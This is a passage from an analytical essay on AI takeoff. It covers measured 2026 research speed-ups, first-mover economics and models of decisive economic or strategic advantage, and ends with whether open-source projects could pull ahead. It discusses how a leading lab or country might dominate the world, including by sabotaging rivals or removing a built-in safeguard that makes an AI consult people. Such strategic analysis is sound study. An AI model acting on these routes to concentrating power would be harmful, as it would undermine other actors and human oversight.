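All these estimates come from years when laboratories were also buying far more computing power. Some software improvements, including the transformer, help much more in large training runs than in small ones, so r could be lower once computing power stops growing. But r could also be higher than estimated, because most estimates leave out improvements made after the main stage of training. They also treat a cleverer AI as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones. Tadepalli finds this implausible, arguing that no number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. Overall, r is probably near 1, but nobody can yet say whether it is above or below.

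### Whether experiments hold the loop back

AI researchers would have to test their ideas, and experiments need chips. If a laboratory has enough chips for ten large experiments a month, a million AI researchers would give it far more ideas to choose from, but still only ten results a month. Tadepalli's model leaves out this limit, and Davidson and Houlden's holds the computing power for experiments constant.

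How much a shortage of chips would slow AI research depends on how easily more thinking can replace more computing. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this from data on wages and research computing at leading laboratories. In their main model, thinking and computing are strong substitutes, so a laboratory short of chips could make up for it with more AI researchers. But when they assumed that experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, extra researchers added almost nothing unless the laboratory also got more chips. Their data were thin, especially on computing, and more importantly, a reasonable change in one assumption reverses the answer.

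The dispute is therefore about whether small experiments show what will work in the largest models. Sometimes they do, and researchers already use very small training runs to predict the results of bigger ones. AI may get better at this. But a small test of the transformer would have badly understated its value. Chan and colleagues note that more efficient software does not solve the problem on its own either. If a new method halves the computing power needed for training, the laboratory can run twice as many experiments of the old size. But its next big model will use the same method to become more advanced, so the experiments relevant to that model will grow too.

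Better judgement about what to test would help more. In some situations, AI systems can already predict more accurately than human experts which research ideas will succeed. A laboratory that could reject nine bad ideas out of ten without testing them would get up to ten times as much out of the same chips. Predicting results seems the most promising way round the bottleneck, although nobody has shown that the predictions stay reliable when the ideas are really new.

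*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists the computing power that runs AI researchers and the power that trains the next model as possible bottlenecks, alongside computing power for experiments. If a laboratory has a fixed stock of chips, running more AI researchers leaves less for experiments and training. Data could also run short. In coding and mathematics, a model can generate its own attempts and check them, but in biology it may have to wait for slow and expensive results from the physical world. AI research is more like coding than biology in this way, which is one reason to expect the loop to start in AI research.

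### What laboratories observed in 2026

By the autumn of 2026 AI wrote most of the code at the leading laboratories, but research had not sped up nearly as much as that might suggest. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". The Russian-language article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) gives the details. AI wrote more than 75 per cent of the company's production code, but the share of code changes that staff handed over to it completely was only 11.9 per cent in September, up from 7.5 per cent in April. DeepMind also surveyed 12 senior staff. People still chose the research directions, designed the experiments and worked out what had gone wrong in training.

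DeepMind's index of Gemini's abilities, which combines 92 tests, rose by 0.118 points a month after 1 April, compared with 0.091 before. The rate was about 30 per cent higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to extra investment and computing power. These results rule out a dramatic acceleration over that period, but a modest one could easily go undetected in a few months of noisy data.

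In November DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded much more impressed, telling the *Financial Times* that self-improvement was driving the recent leap in Gemini's abilities, as Mathur (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*. Google had released more Gemini 4 models by then, so AI may have been contributing more than it had in September. But Kavukcuoglu did not quantify the effect, as unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026) points out, and he had products to promote. The October report is better evidence until Google publishes newer measurements.

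Anthropic's models showed a more striking jump in April, when the company announced Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Anthropic's figures show its models improving either 1.86 or 4.28 times as fast as before, depending on which earlier model marks the start of the faster period. An estimate that varies this much with the starting point is a poor measure of speed. The post also notes that Mythos Preview was probably larger than its predecessors, so some of the jump may have come from computing power, as at DeepMind.

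Anthropic said that the overall speed-up in its research and development was "well short of" twofold, according to a July note on the company's researchers (METR, 2026). The note explains that individual researchers could still be working more than twice as fast, because research also depends on computing power and AI does not give the laboratory more chips. Its author guesses that overall progress would be twice as fast once researchers were about 3.5 times as productive, perhaps within a year or so.

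Counting lines of code overstates how much AI speeds up research. AI may use more than twice as many lines as a person for the same task, and people ask it for programs they would never have bothered to write themselves. Epoch AI found signs of growing help from AI in the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, but for much the same reason it treats its estimate of the time saved as an upper limit. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes surveying employees who have thought carefully about how much AI helps them, then adjusting for low-value work. The result would still be subjective, but it would be a better measure of research than lines of code.

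A more useful figure is the share of all research work that AI can do with little help. At Anthropic, AI completed 1 per cent of research and development work with only high-level supervision in March 2026 and 26 per cent in August, according to company figures that Chan and colleagues cite. If AI did that 26 per cent instantly and all the staff moved to the remaining 74 per cent, research would go about 1.35 times as fast, which fits with a speed-up well short of twofold.

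A small speed-up today is weak evidence against a large one later, because most of the acceleration comes from automating the last fraction of the work. By the same arithmetic, automating 50 per cent of the work would make research twice as fast, 80 per cent five times as fast and 90 per cent ten times as fast, if nothing else got in the way. The last fraction is also likely to be the hardest to automate. GPT-6, for example, still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. Chan and colleagues tentatively extrapolate from METR's time horizons that by mid-2028 AI will be able to carry out research projects lasting months. Staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, interviewed for a report published in October, expected full self-improvement to begin much sooner, within 3 to 12 months.

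## When a temporary lead becomes lasting dominance

Even if AI research speeds up greatly, the first laboratory to benefit may not stay ahead for long. Business researchers have studied early leads for decades, and most of those leads faded.

### What being first is worth in business

*First-Mover Advantages* (1988), by Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery, popularised the term and describes three ways a pioneering firm can benefit. It can keep a lead in technology through patents, secrecy or experience that lowers its costs. It can take scarce assets, such as raw materials or good sites, before its rivals do. And it can win customers who would later find it expensive to change supplier. Lieberman and Montgomery later added network effects, which make a product more valuable to each user as more people use it.

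Followers have advantages of their own. They can learn from the pioneer's mistakes, wait until it is clear which design works best, and adopt a new technology without worrying about losing sales of an old one. In *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (2012), Lieberman and Montgomery cite research from 1981 in which copying a patented invention cost imitators about 65 per cent of what the pioneer had spent. Imitators copied 60 per cent of such inventions within four years. Rivals have also become quicker to enter the market for a major new product, taking an average of 33 years around 1900 but 3.4 years for products launched between 1967 and 1986.

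The evidence on whether pioneers do better overall is mixed. They often hold a larger share of the market, but one large study found that they made higher profits for only 12 to 14 years and lower profits after that. Many older studies overstated pioneers' success because firms that entered first and failed had dropped out of the records, so researchers mistook the surviving followers for pioneers. Two researchers who traced the history of 36 kinds of product found that 47 per cent of the real pioneers had failed. Lieberman now thinks first movers do badly on balance, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs*.

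Early control of scarce assets is probably the most important of these advantages for AI. A company that buys most of next year's advanced chips leaves fewer for its rivals, even if they know all its methods. A lead in technology looks less secure, because pioneers tend to last longest where technology changes slowly, and AI changes very fast. Switching costs vary. A person can try another chatbot in minutes, but a company that has built its software around one supplier's agents has more to lose by changing.

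Some firms carry a lead from one generation of technology to the next. Samsung made high profits early in each generation of memory chips, when it had little competition, and spent them on being first with the next. But even a successful pioneer usually ends up with no more than a good share of one market. The first firm to offer a given type of money market fund, for example, held on average 29 per cent of the market for that type. To dominate everyone else, an AI developer would need a lead that keeps growing.

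### How a constant lag can become a growing gap

Suppose two AI projects follow exactly the same path, with one always six months behind the other. If ability doubles every year, the leader is always 2^0.5, or about 1.41, times as capable as the follower.

Now suppose that ability grows in proportion to 1/(T − t), where t is the present date and T is the date at which the leader's curve would reach infinity. When the leader is d months from that point, a follower six months behind is d + 6 months from it, so the leader is (d + 6)/d times as capable. With six months left, the ratio is 2. With one month left it is 7, and with one week left it is about 27. The ratio grows without limit even though the follower stays six months behind.

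The gap can keep growing even if the curve never reaches infinity. Suppose ability doubles once in the first year, twice in the second, three times in the third and so on, with the doublings spread evenly over each year. A six-month lead makes the leader 1.41 times as capable as the follower at the end of the first year, 4 times at the end of the fourth and 32 times at the end of the tenth. The gap widens because each year contains more doublings than the one before.

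Real growth eventually runs into limits, and then the follower catches up. If the leader's progress stops a week before T, the follower reaches the same level 26 weeks later. But for about 22 of those weeks, the leader is still more than five times as capable as the follower. It therefore has about five months to make its temporary advantage last, perhaps by buying scarce assets or stopping its rivals.

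### When economic feedback widens a lead

The projects in this example have no effect on each other. In a real economy, the follower can copy the leader, and the leader can use its profits to get further ahead. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) tried to work out which effect would be stronger. His model compares two competing groups of countries on the quality of their AI, how widely their economies use it, and how much computing hardware they have. He defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that reinforces itself until the follower has no realistic way to restore the balance.

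The model is simplest when there are plenty of chips. Let x be the leader's advantage in the quality of its AI and z its advantage in how widely it uses AI, both on a logarithmic scale on which zero means that the two sides are equal. Once the effects of the initial head start have faded, the equations are, with the letters slightly simplified:

- change in x per year = βz − ax
- change in z per year = ρx − bz

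Here a and b are the rates at which the follower catches up in quality and in use. β measures how much a country improves its AI by using it, and ρ measures how much its use of AI grows as the AI improves. The lead closes only if a × b is larger than β × ρ. If a and b are both 0.2 and β and ρ are both 0.1, the lead eventually halves about every seven years. If β and ρ are both 0.3 instead, it doubles about every seven years.

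A lead can grow in three ways in this model. If better AI speeds up AI research enough, a becomes negative and the lead in quality reinforces itself, as in an intelligence explosion. If a and b are both positive, the lead can still grow because wider use improves the AI and better AI leads to wider use. When chips are scarce, the leader can spend its extra income on more of them, use more AI and learn more from using it. A chip shortage slows the leader, but it can protect the lead if the follower cannot afford to keep up.

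Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges, giving the leader a head start of between three months and two years. The lead closed in roughly a fifth of the runs. The leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 39 to 62 per cent of runs, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment responded. In the remaining runs the lead was still growing, but the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer after 20 years. A longer head start made the hundredfold gap more common but had little effect on how often the lead closed.

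These percentages depend heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose. He let *a* take any value from 0.30 down to −0.50 with equal probability, so in about five-eighths of the runs a lead in quality reinforced itself, which in this model is enough on its own to make the lead grow. Unsurprisingly, 96 per cent of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap had a self-reinforcing lead. To get −0.50, he assumed that automation makes the leader's software research four times as fast, that half of software progress matters for the overall quality of its AI, and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader. All three assumptions could easily be wrong.

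The ranges for β and ρ also favour the leader. Both run from 0 to 1 because there is no good evidence on their size. At the fastest catch-up rate Sytsma allows, a × b is about 0.11, and about two-thirds of random pairs of β and ρ have a product higher than that. So even a follower that catches up as fast as the model permits will usually fall further behind while chips are plentiful. The equations are more informative than the percentages because they show what to measure to know whether a lead will last.

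The growth in the simulations is also much slower than in a foom. In a shorter essay, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma reports that a hundredfold gap took a median of about 10 years to reach with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one. He also tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. Strong measures to slow the leader's research and its access to chips prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 per cent of the cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12 per cent of those with one. Weaker measures often worked better than stronger ones if the follower took them earlier.

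The model leaves out third countries and alliances, and assumes that AI can replace human workers completely. It also assumes that catching up does not get easier as the follower falls further behind. Sytsma notes that if it did, the lead would eventually settle at a very large but finite size.

### Whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asked whether the country that leads in AI could produce nearly all of the world's output without fighting anyone. He first assumes that countries do not trade or copy one another. If they all grow exponentially at the same rate, their relative sizes never change. But AI could let a country turn output into more workers, who produce more output, so its growth rate would rise as its economy grew. A country that started out bigger would then grow faster.

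Davidson illustrates this with the equation Y(t) = Y0/(1 − kY0t), where Y0 is a country's starting output and k is the same for every country. This is the 1/(T − t) curve again, except that a larger economy has an earlier T. Suppose one country starts with twice the output of another. Halfway to its T, the larger country has three times the other's output, and nine-tenths of the way there, it has 11 times as much. Differences in size therefore grow even when neither country has a head start.

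Trade changes this, because countries that trade grow more like one large economy. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If the countries that produce the rest traded with one another and had the same AI, they would outgrow the United States. A country therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. Davidson thinks a leader in AI could reach that level, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. The United States and its allies already produce more than half.

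A country with more than half of world output would still depend on foreign suppliers. If the United States cut off trade, for example, it would have to rediscover much of what the Dutch company ASML knows about making machines for chip production. Davidson thinks the leader might accept that setback. If cutting off trade made every country's output fall by two-thirds, the leader would still have more than half of world output. And if output were doubling every few weeks, it would soon recover. The leader might also use the threat of cutting off trade to negotiate terms that let it keep growing faster than everyone else.

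Davidson thinks diffusion is a much stronger objection, because others can copy technology that the leader has to discover. He points out that OpenAI made systems like o1, its first reasoning model, much easier to reproduce just by announcing o1 with a graph of how its performance improved with more computing power. American companies would also want to sell their AI abroad, because most of the world's workers and factories are there. A German firm might use an American AI to learn how to build advanced robots in its existing factories. Germany would then have the robots and much of the knowledge of how to make them.

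The United States could prevent this only by stopping its own companies from making profitable sales. Davidson thinks that would take a large, well-coordinated effort. A small group that had seized power might manage it, as might a group of allied countries that wanted to outgrow authoritarian ones. Existing limits on chip exports are a step towards the allied effort. But the allies would have to worry that a majority of them could later outgrow the rest in the same way. A single country has less to fear because its government can stop part of it from breaking away.

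A country that produced 90 per cent of the world's output would eventually lose that share, because others would catch up once it reached the limits of technology. But while it led, it could claim resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled most of the solar system would have far more energy than all the others. Davidson is unsure whether a country with 60 per cent of world output could take more than 60 per cent of these resources. Taking a larger share might not be necessary, because a country that temporarily produced 90 per cent of world output could keep that share permanently by claiming 90 per cent of the resources.

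Davidson thinks a single company could outgrow the world too, though he considers it unlikely. It would first need to control nearly all of the best AI for months or years. Then it would need more machinery and buildings than everyone else put together, and the world has about $400 trillion worth. If the company began with $1 trillion worth and doubled it every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. Davidson expected a doubling to take about a year just after the arrival of AGI. He later decided the company would have better AI than the first AGI by the time it mattered, which made the scenario somewhat more plausible. Throughout this period, the company would still have to keep its government from intervening.

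The analysis deliberately leaves out military force. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace objected that economic size does not give a country control over a nuclear power. The American economy is about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, but the United States cannot dictate to it. Davidson agreed that he should have discussed this, but replied that a country so far ahead might eventually be able to destroy its rivals' nuclear weapons before they could use them. That would be a military advantage, not just the result of a bigger economy.

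### Whether a leader could hoard its ideas

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that a single project could win even if AI progress looked like the Industrial Revolution but ran 10 to 100 times as fast. He thought that several times in the past 300 years, one country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier, and gave the example of Germany in 1939 against the world of 1910. If progress were 10 times as fast, a lead of three years might be enough, and at 100 times, four months might be. One reader doubted the example, arguing that Germany's tanks would have run out of fuel without the trade and industry of 1939.

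Kokotajlo's leader can stay ahead without making more discoveries than the rest of the world, because it uses what others publish and keeps its own discoveries secret. Its lead is small at first, but will grow if having more ideas helps a project find new ones faster. He thought a company could keep its secrets for long enough. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build an atomic bomb. The company also might not need to sell anything for a few years, since the AI laboratory DeepMind was then losing about a billion dollars a year of its parent company's money.

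Kokotajlo was answering Christiano's view of takeoff. Christiano objected, much as Hanson had, that a company that hoards its ideas gives up income it needs for further research. He added that very fast growth would make hoarding even harder, because investors rich enough to fund a project one year would be poor compared with the next year's investors. Kokotajlo suggested that a government could solve this by taxing the growing economy to pay for a secret project. Christiano agreed that a major power might pull ahead but did not think a company would.

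However, a company may be able to sell the use of its AI while keeping its methods secret, as Google does with its search engine. Rivals could still learn something from the outputs through distillation, but probably not everything. Christiano's argument is therefore strongest for companies that have to reveal their methods to make money.

Kokotajlo himself later found a different mistake. In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), he explains that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a project has 1,000 secret ideas and its rivals find 1,000 new ideas a year, so the project is a year ahead. If everyone then starts finding ideas ten times as fast, its rivals need only about five weeks to find another 1,000. To stay a year ahead, the project would need 10,000 secret ideas.

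He compares the projects to two identical cars that speed up as they join a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. This is the case where every project keeps all its ideas secret. If 90 per cent of the leader's new ideas come from published work, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance still grows slightly, but the second car is soon much less than three seconds behind.

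Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong. He agreed with a reader that the ability to dominate might depend on the number of secret ideas rather than on time, but the argument still fails on that basis. By his own reasoning, a four-month lead when progress is 100 times as fast contains about as many ideas as a 30-year lead at the old speed. A laboratory that starts out one year ahead has far fewer secrets than that. To build up that many, it would have to produce a large share of the world's new ideas itself. Kokotajlo guessed that a company doing about 30 per cent of the important research at the start of a slow takeoff might still succeed.

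### Whether AI researchers would stop the leaks

In a later exchange with Davidson about the Forethought analysis, Kokotajlo argued that leaks would almost stop once AI did the research. Ideas now spread partly because people change jobs, talk to one another and spy for other countries. If no people work on the most important research, there is nobody to bribe or hire away. The leader would also have the best AI to defend its computers. Rivals could still buy its products and take them apart, but human engineers would work no faster than before. If the leader were progressing 100 times as fast as people do now, its products would be out of date long before anyone copied them.

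Davidson replied that rivals would have AI too. If AI makes invention 100 times as fast, it should also speed up copying, because copiers would have similar help and start with more clues. He also doubted that spying accounts for much of the current spread of technology, because companies reveal a lot by publishing their results and selling their products.

Their disagreement depended mainly on how good the rivals' AI would be. Kokotajlo was imagining a leader with superintelligence and rivals without it. In *AI 2027*, a scenario he helped write, a project six months behind still lacks AI as good as the best human researchers when the leader's research is already going 100 times as fast. Davidson estimated that, in an explosion like that one, a six-month lead could be worth as much as having 1,000 times as many researchers, who also think four times as fast and are much cleverer. He agreed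 that rivals might then be unable to copy new technology in time.

But Davidson expected improvements in software to level off eventually, which would let the rivals catch up in AI while the leader was still building factories and robots. Kokotajlo thought the leader would build so quickly that it might already have more than half of the world's useful industrial capacity by the time they caught up. Davidson also thought that a company such as ASML could refuse a bad offer from the leader, wait six months and work with the runner-up instead. Kokotajlo answered that the leader would try to slow the runner-up down in the meantime, perhaps through politics or sabotage, and Davidson considered this Kokotajlo's strongest point.

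Even if Kokotajlo is right about people, leaks might continue in another form. When an AI does the research, much of the skill is in its weights. A thief who copied them would get the researcher as well as its discoveries, if the thief had enough chips to run it. The leader would have far fewer people to watch, but a single theft could harm it much more.

### When being first brings no large advantage

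In the earlier example, the leader's advantage depends heavily on the length of the lag. A leader one week from T is 27 times as capable as a follower six months behind, but only twice as capable as one a week behind. If the lag is always half the time the leader has left before T, the leader is never more than 1.5 times as capable, however fast they both improve. First-mover advantage therefore stays small in a fast takeoff only if copying speeds up along with research. Rivals would need good AI and enough chips of their own, and some way to find out what the leader has discovered.

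They would have much more time if growth were steady or slowed. If ability doubles every year, the leader in the example is never more than 1.41 times as capable as the follower. An early limit to progress has a similar effect, even if growth speeds up at first. If progress on the 1/(T − t) curve stops when the leader is still six months from T, the leader is never more than twice as capable.

A larger gap might do no lasting harm if the leader cannot use it to gain a permanent advantage. In the example, the leader has about five months before the follower gets close. Chip factories take years to build, so the leader probably could not greatly increase the world's chip supply in that time. But it could buy a large share of the existing supply, or persuade its government to keep chips from its rivals. Rivals have a good chance of catching up if they can still get chips, energy and customers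 throughout those months. Otherwise, they may fall permanently behind even if they know everything the leader knows.

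## Whether an open-source project could be the one that pulls ahead

A foom requires an advantage that rivals lack, but an open project publishes its software advances. If its AI finds a better way to improve itself, any company with more chips can run the same method on a larger scale. An open project therefore seems unlikely to start a foom, let alone complete one.

Open-source development could still produce a runaway lead in three ways. The project could race ahead between releases, which is the only case in which the project itself wins. An outsider with more computing power could take the published work, keep its own improvements private and race ahead. Or the open community as a whole could overtake the closed companies without any one project leading it. This last case would not be a foom in Hanson's sense, because thousands of contributors around the world are not a small team.

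### Racing ahead between releases

Bostrom points out that people who share an idea freely can still profit from it. Others need time and effort to copy it, so the originator has it alone for a while even if no law prevents copying. The originator is also the first to know that the idea works, and can act on that knowledge before prices change. For example, an AI project that had found a much better use for chips could buy a lot of them before anyone else knew how valuable they were about to become. Doing original research also builds the skill needed to understand and use other people's research.

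The originator of an idea may also own something that the idea makes more valuable. Bostrom's example is a mining company that invents a way to reach previously inaccessible ore. Competitors may copy the technique, but the company still owns its ore. In AI, Nvidia can give away its Nemotron models and sell the chips they run on. An open project might own chips, private data or a popular product. It can also attract able young researchers who want to make their names by publishing.

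Some of these advantages help much less against a strong rival than against a weak one. Goertzel and Pitt noticed that terrorist groups make little use of dangerous public technologies, apparently because their members seldom have the skill to turn public knowledge into working systems. This need for skill protects an open project from amateurs, but a leading AI company has plenty of it, and coding agents now give some of it to everyone else. Chips and private data are more lasting advantages, because a project can keep them while publishing its papers, code and weights.

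How long the head start lasts depends on how often the project publishes. If it publishes continuously, its lead is only the time rivals need to read, test and adopt the work. Many developers of open-weight models are slower to publish. @IT reports that, according to RedMonk, the delay between announcing a model and releasing its weights has been growing, and the reasons have shifted from safety checks to business. Meta released the weights of Llama 2 on the day it announced the model, but took 96 days with Llama 3.1.

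Suppose an open project has a sixteenth of its rivals' computing power, roughly China's position relative to the United States according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. To draw level, it would need four doublings of software efficiency that nobody else has. If the first doubling takes six months, all four take about 1.7 years when Eth and Davidson's r is 1.2, and about 1.3 years when it is 2. If AI makes research ten times as fast, those times fall to about nine weeks and seven weeks.

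A 96-day delay before release would then be long enough, whereas a project that published every week would have given away most of its gains in the meantime. Even these figures are too favorable to the open project, because they are based on the assumptions that its rivals make no progress and that a project with fewer chips can do research just as fast.

Once the project publishes, its rivals can run the improved software on sixteen times as many chips and regain the lead. To stay ahead, the project would have to use those few weeks to acquire much more computing power or obstruct its rivals, or else stop publishing. Its funders and its government would probably press it to stop, and its staff might want to if the AI frightened them. Meta moved from open models to a closed one, Muse Spark, with much less at stake, as OpenAI had done before it. If an open project won a race like this, it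 would probably have stopped being open by then.

### Taking the published work and racing ahead with it

An outsider starts with everything the open project has published and adds something of its own, either a new idea or more chips. Bostrom models how sharing ideas changes the odds. Suppose that building advanced AI takes k key ideas, and that a researcher finds any given one at an average rate of r per year. The chance of not finding it in y years is e^(−ry), so the chance of finding it is p = 1 − e^(−ry). A team of n people who share everything searches n times as fast, so its chance is q = 1 − e^(−rny). The lone researcher finds all k ideas with probability p^k, and the team does so with probability q^k.

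Take a team of 20 and set ry at 0.1. That could mean one year's work by someone who would need ten years, on average, to find a particular idea. The results when five ideas are necessary are:

| Ideas still to find | Lone researcher's chance | Team's chance | Team's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five, in secret | 1 in 128,000 | 48% | about 62,000 times |
| One, with four already public | 9.5% | 86% | about 9 times |

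When everyone works in secret, there is less than a 1 per cent chance that any of a thousand lone researchers will find all five ideas, because they keep rediscovering one another's ideas. When four ideas are public, twenty people working separately are exactly as likely to find the last one as the team of twenty. If the team is competing with a thousand lone researchers, it has only about a 2 per cent chance of finding that idea first.

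Openness helps small groups if the world already has enough computing power for very advanced AI and lacks only one last idea. Bostrom calls this spare computing power a hardware overhang. The winner would be someone who used the ideas already published, found the last one and kept it secret. An open project that found the last idea and published it as usual would have only the short head start that any originator has.

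If chips are the bottleneck, publishing the ideas helps whoever owns the most chips. Bostrom thought this would tie power over the future more closely to existing wealth and political power, because people can buy computing power and governments can, to some extent, control it. He also thought a single company or small group was more likely to make a critical discovery than to gain control of most of the world's computers. In 2016 he could not tell whether openness would help an unknown group or the already powerful, because it was unclear whether hardware or software would be the bottleneck.

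Bostrom calls his model too simple to be realistic, and one of its simplifications, treating n as a number of people, matters more now than it did then. If AI does the research, n becomes the number of AI researchers a project can run, which depends on its chips. If OpenAI could run 20 million, as Chan and colleagues estimated, an outsider with a thousandth as many chips could run 20,000. Even if only one idea were missing, OpenAI would be about a thousand times as likely to find it first.

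Once AI does the research, a shortage of ideas also favours whoever has the most chips, and a lone inventor loses most of the advantage that openness gave. This assumes that copies of the same AI search as independently as separate people do. If 20 million copies all overlook the same idea, a person with an unusual approach could still find it first.

### Overtaking the closed companies together

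Goertzel hoped that an open movement could beat the large companies. In *Transparent AGI* (2016), a post on his blog Multiverse According to Ben, he answered critics who expected those companies to buy any small group that made real progress. He thought some people could not be bought because they were already rich, like OpenAI's backers, or too idealistic, like his colleagues at OpenCog. If such people started an open movement that "takes off fast enough", he thought it might win. His example was Linux, an open-source operating system that he thought was beating the big companies' systems in some important ways.

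Goertzel admitted that the comparison with Linux was inexact, but he chose it because he thought AGI was more like the core of an operating system than a user interface. Open-source programmers have done well at difficult technical work such as the core, while commercial companies have usually made better interfaces. OpenAI has since become a poor example of people who wouldn't give up openness for money, but the comparison with Linux doesn't depend on that example.

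Whether an open-source project could pull ahead depends on what AGI turns out to be like. Goertzel accepted that if a fairly simple trick would let anyone who knew it build something dramatically better than everything before it, there was a reasonable case for secrecy, provided one trusted the people who held the secret. But he expected AGI to be a large system of many different parts that would take years to build. Over that time, employees changing jobs would carry the secrets out of any company that tried to keep them. A varied community would also have a lot to contribute, because academics and hobbyists would look after parts that no company needed for its business. This is close to Hanson's view that progress comes from thousands of small insights.

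Today's AI fits Goertzel's description in some ways. People can separately improve the choice of data, the training code, the tests and the software around a large model. But training produces the model as a whole, so a volunteer cannot fix one part of it and send the fix back, as a Linux programmer can. Testing is also much more expensive. A Linux programmer can try out a change on an ordinary computer, while testing a new idea for training large models may take thousands of chips.

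Goertzel's other advice would make it harder for an open project to race anyone. He and Pitt wanted early self-improvement to go slowly, so they proposed giving an AI a strong built-in motive to consult people and other AIs whenever it modified itself. An open project can follow this advice, but another group can copy the code, remove whatever makes the AI consult others, and go faster. Goertzel and Pitt foresaw a similar contest between a cautious team and a hurried one, each developing its own fork of the same program.

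They hoped that a community of AIs with similar ethics and power could correct a member that began to misbehave, but conceded that this would not work if one member went through a hard takeoff and left the others far behind. The community might still have time to respond if the others controlled most of the computers, because the runaway AI would have to take those over. The defence therefore depends on spreading computing power widely, which publishing code does not do.

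If recent trends continued, open-weight models would catch up with closed ones in about eleven months and then overtake them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the two using METR's time horizons, which measure the length of task a model can complete. It puts open-weight models about 4.4 months behind, but their time horizons have been doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models.

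Fast progress by an open-source project doesn't necessarily mean it could pull ahead, because a follower can sometimes go faster than the leader without being able to pass. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* compares the Chinese companies, which make most of the best open-weight models, to a water-skier behind a speedboat. American companies now spend more than half of their computing power on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many ways of reaching a goal and learns from those that work. Chinese companies can get some of the same abilities much more cheaply through distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another.

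ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind the leaders and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow them closely. ChinaTalk calls this "drafting", after the way cyclists ride behind a leader to shelter from the wind. Drafting includes distillation, adopting methods that the leaders have already shown to work, buying the same specialised training data for less, and spying.

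Open developers who caught up would lose much of this help just when they needed to move ahead. Some of it may be disappearing already. Anthropic says its recent defences have cut the data that distillers collect from it by 90 to 99 per cent, though it also says the defences may not keep working. If American companies fell behind, they could easily copy the open developers, who would have published their weights and often their methods. To overtake the closed companies for good, the open community would have to produce more new ideas than those companies do and have enough chips to use them.

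### How much computing power open projects have

Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, called for open-source AI so that the public could see how AI works and what people use it for. But he did not expect openness to let small groups compete, because he argued that the first human-level AI would need more computing power than all but a few institutions have. Its owners would then pull further ahead by spending the money it earned on better AI. He expected a few large AIs to shape the world, even without a fast takeoff.

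Hibbard also argued that the need for computing power made a fast takeoff unlikely. He thought the winner of the race would already have enormous computers and fairly efficient software, so neither could then improve explosively. His claim about software now looks doubtful, since Tadepalli found that efficiency has kept rising fast.

His other evidence came from mammals' brains, which differ in volume by a factor of about ten thousand. A measure of how many steps separate one neuron from another stays at about 2.6 across them. A larger brain needs more connections per neuron to keep this measure constant, so adding neurons to an AI might become increasingly difficult if AI has to work the same way. But engineers can try designs that evolution never did, and evidence from brains is weak evidence about those designs.

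The part of his argument about who would own the computers has held up much better. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You of Epoch AI in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. In all of 2023 it spent $433 million, about what it now spends in four days. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists several fully open projects, including Pythia from EleutherAI, OLMo from the research institute Ai2, SmolLM from Hugging Face, and Marin. None of the groups behind them has a budget close to Anthropic's.

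Companies such as Moonshot, which makes Kimi, and Alibaba have far more chips than these groups, but they publish less. None of the 16 notable open releases that Mozilla examined came with the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. But each of America's technology giants has a larger stock of advanced chips than all of its Chinese competitors combined, according to the Hindustan Times article. The money that Hibbard expected to keep the leaders ahead also goes mostly to closed companies. 80,000 Hours puts the combined income of China's six leading AI companies at about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn.

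Goertzel and Pitt mention SETI@home as a possible model for OpenCog. SETI@home used spare time on volunteers' home computers to search for signals from other civilisations. A million volunteers would each have to contribute computing worth about $40,000 a year to match Anthropic's current annual spending of about $40 billion. Home computers would also be a bad substitute for a data centre because the chips that train a large model have to exchange results constantly, and home internet connections are slow.

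### What people can do with the weights alone

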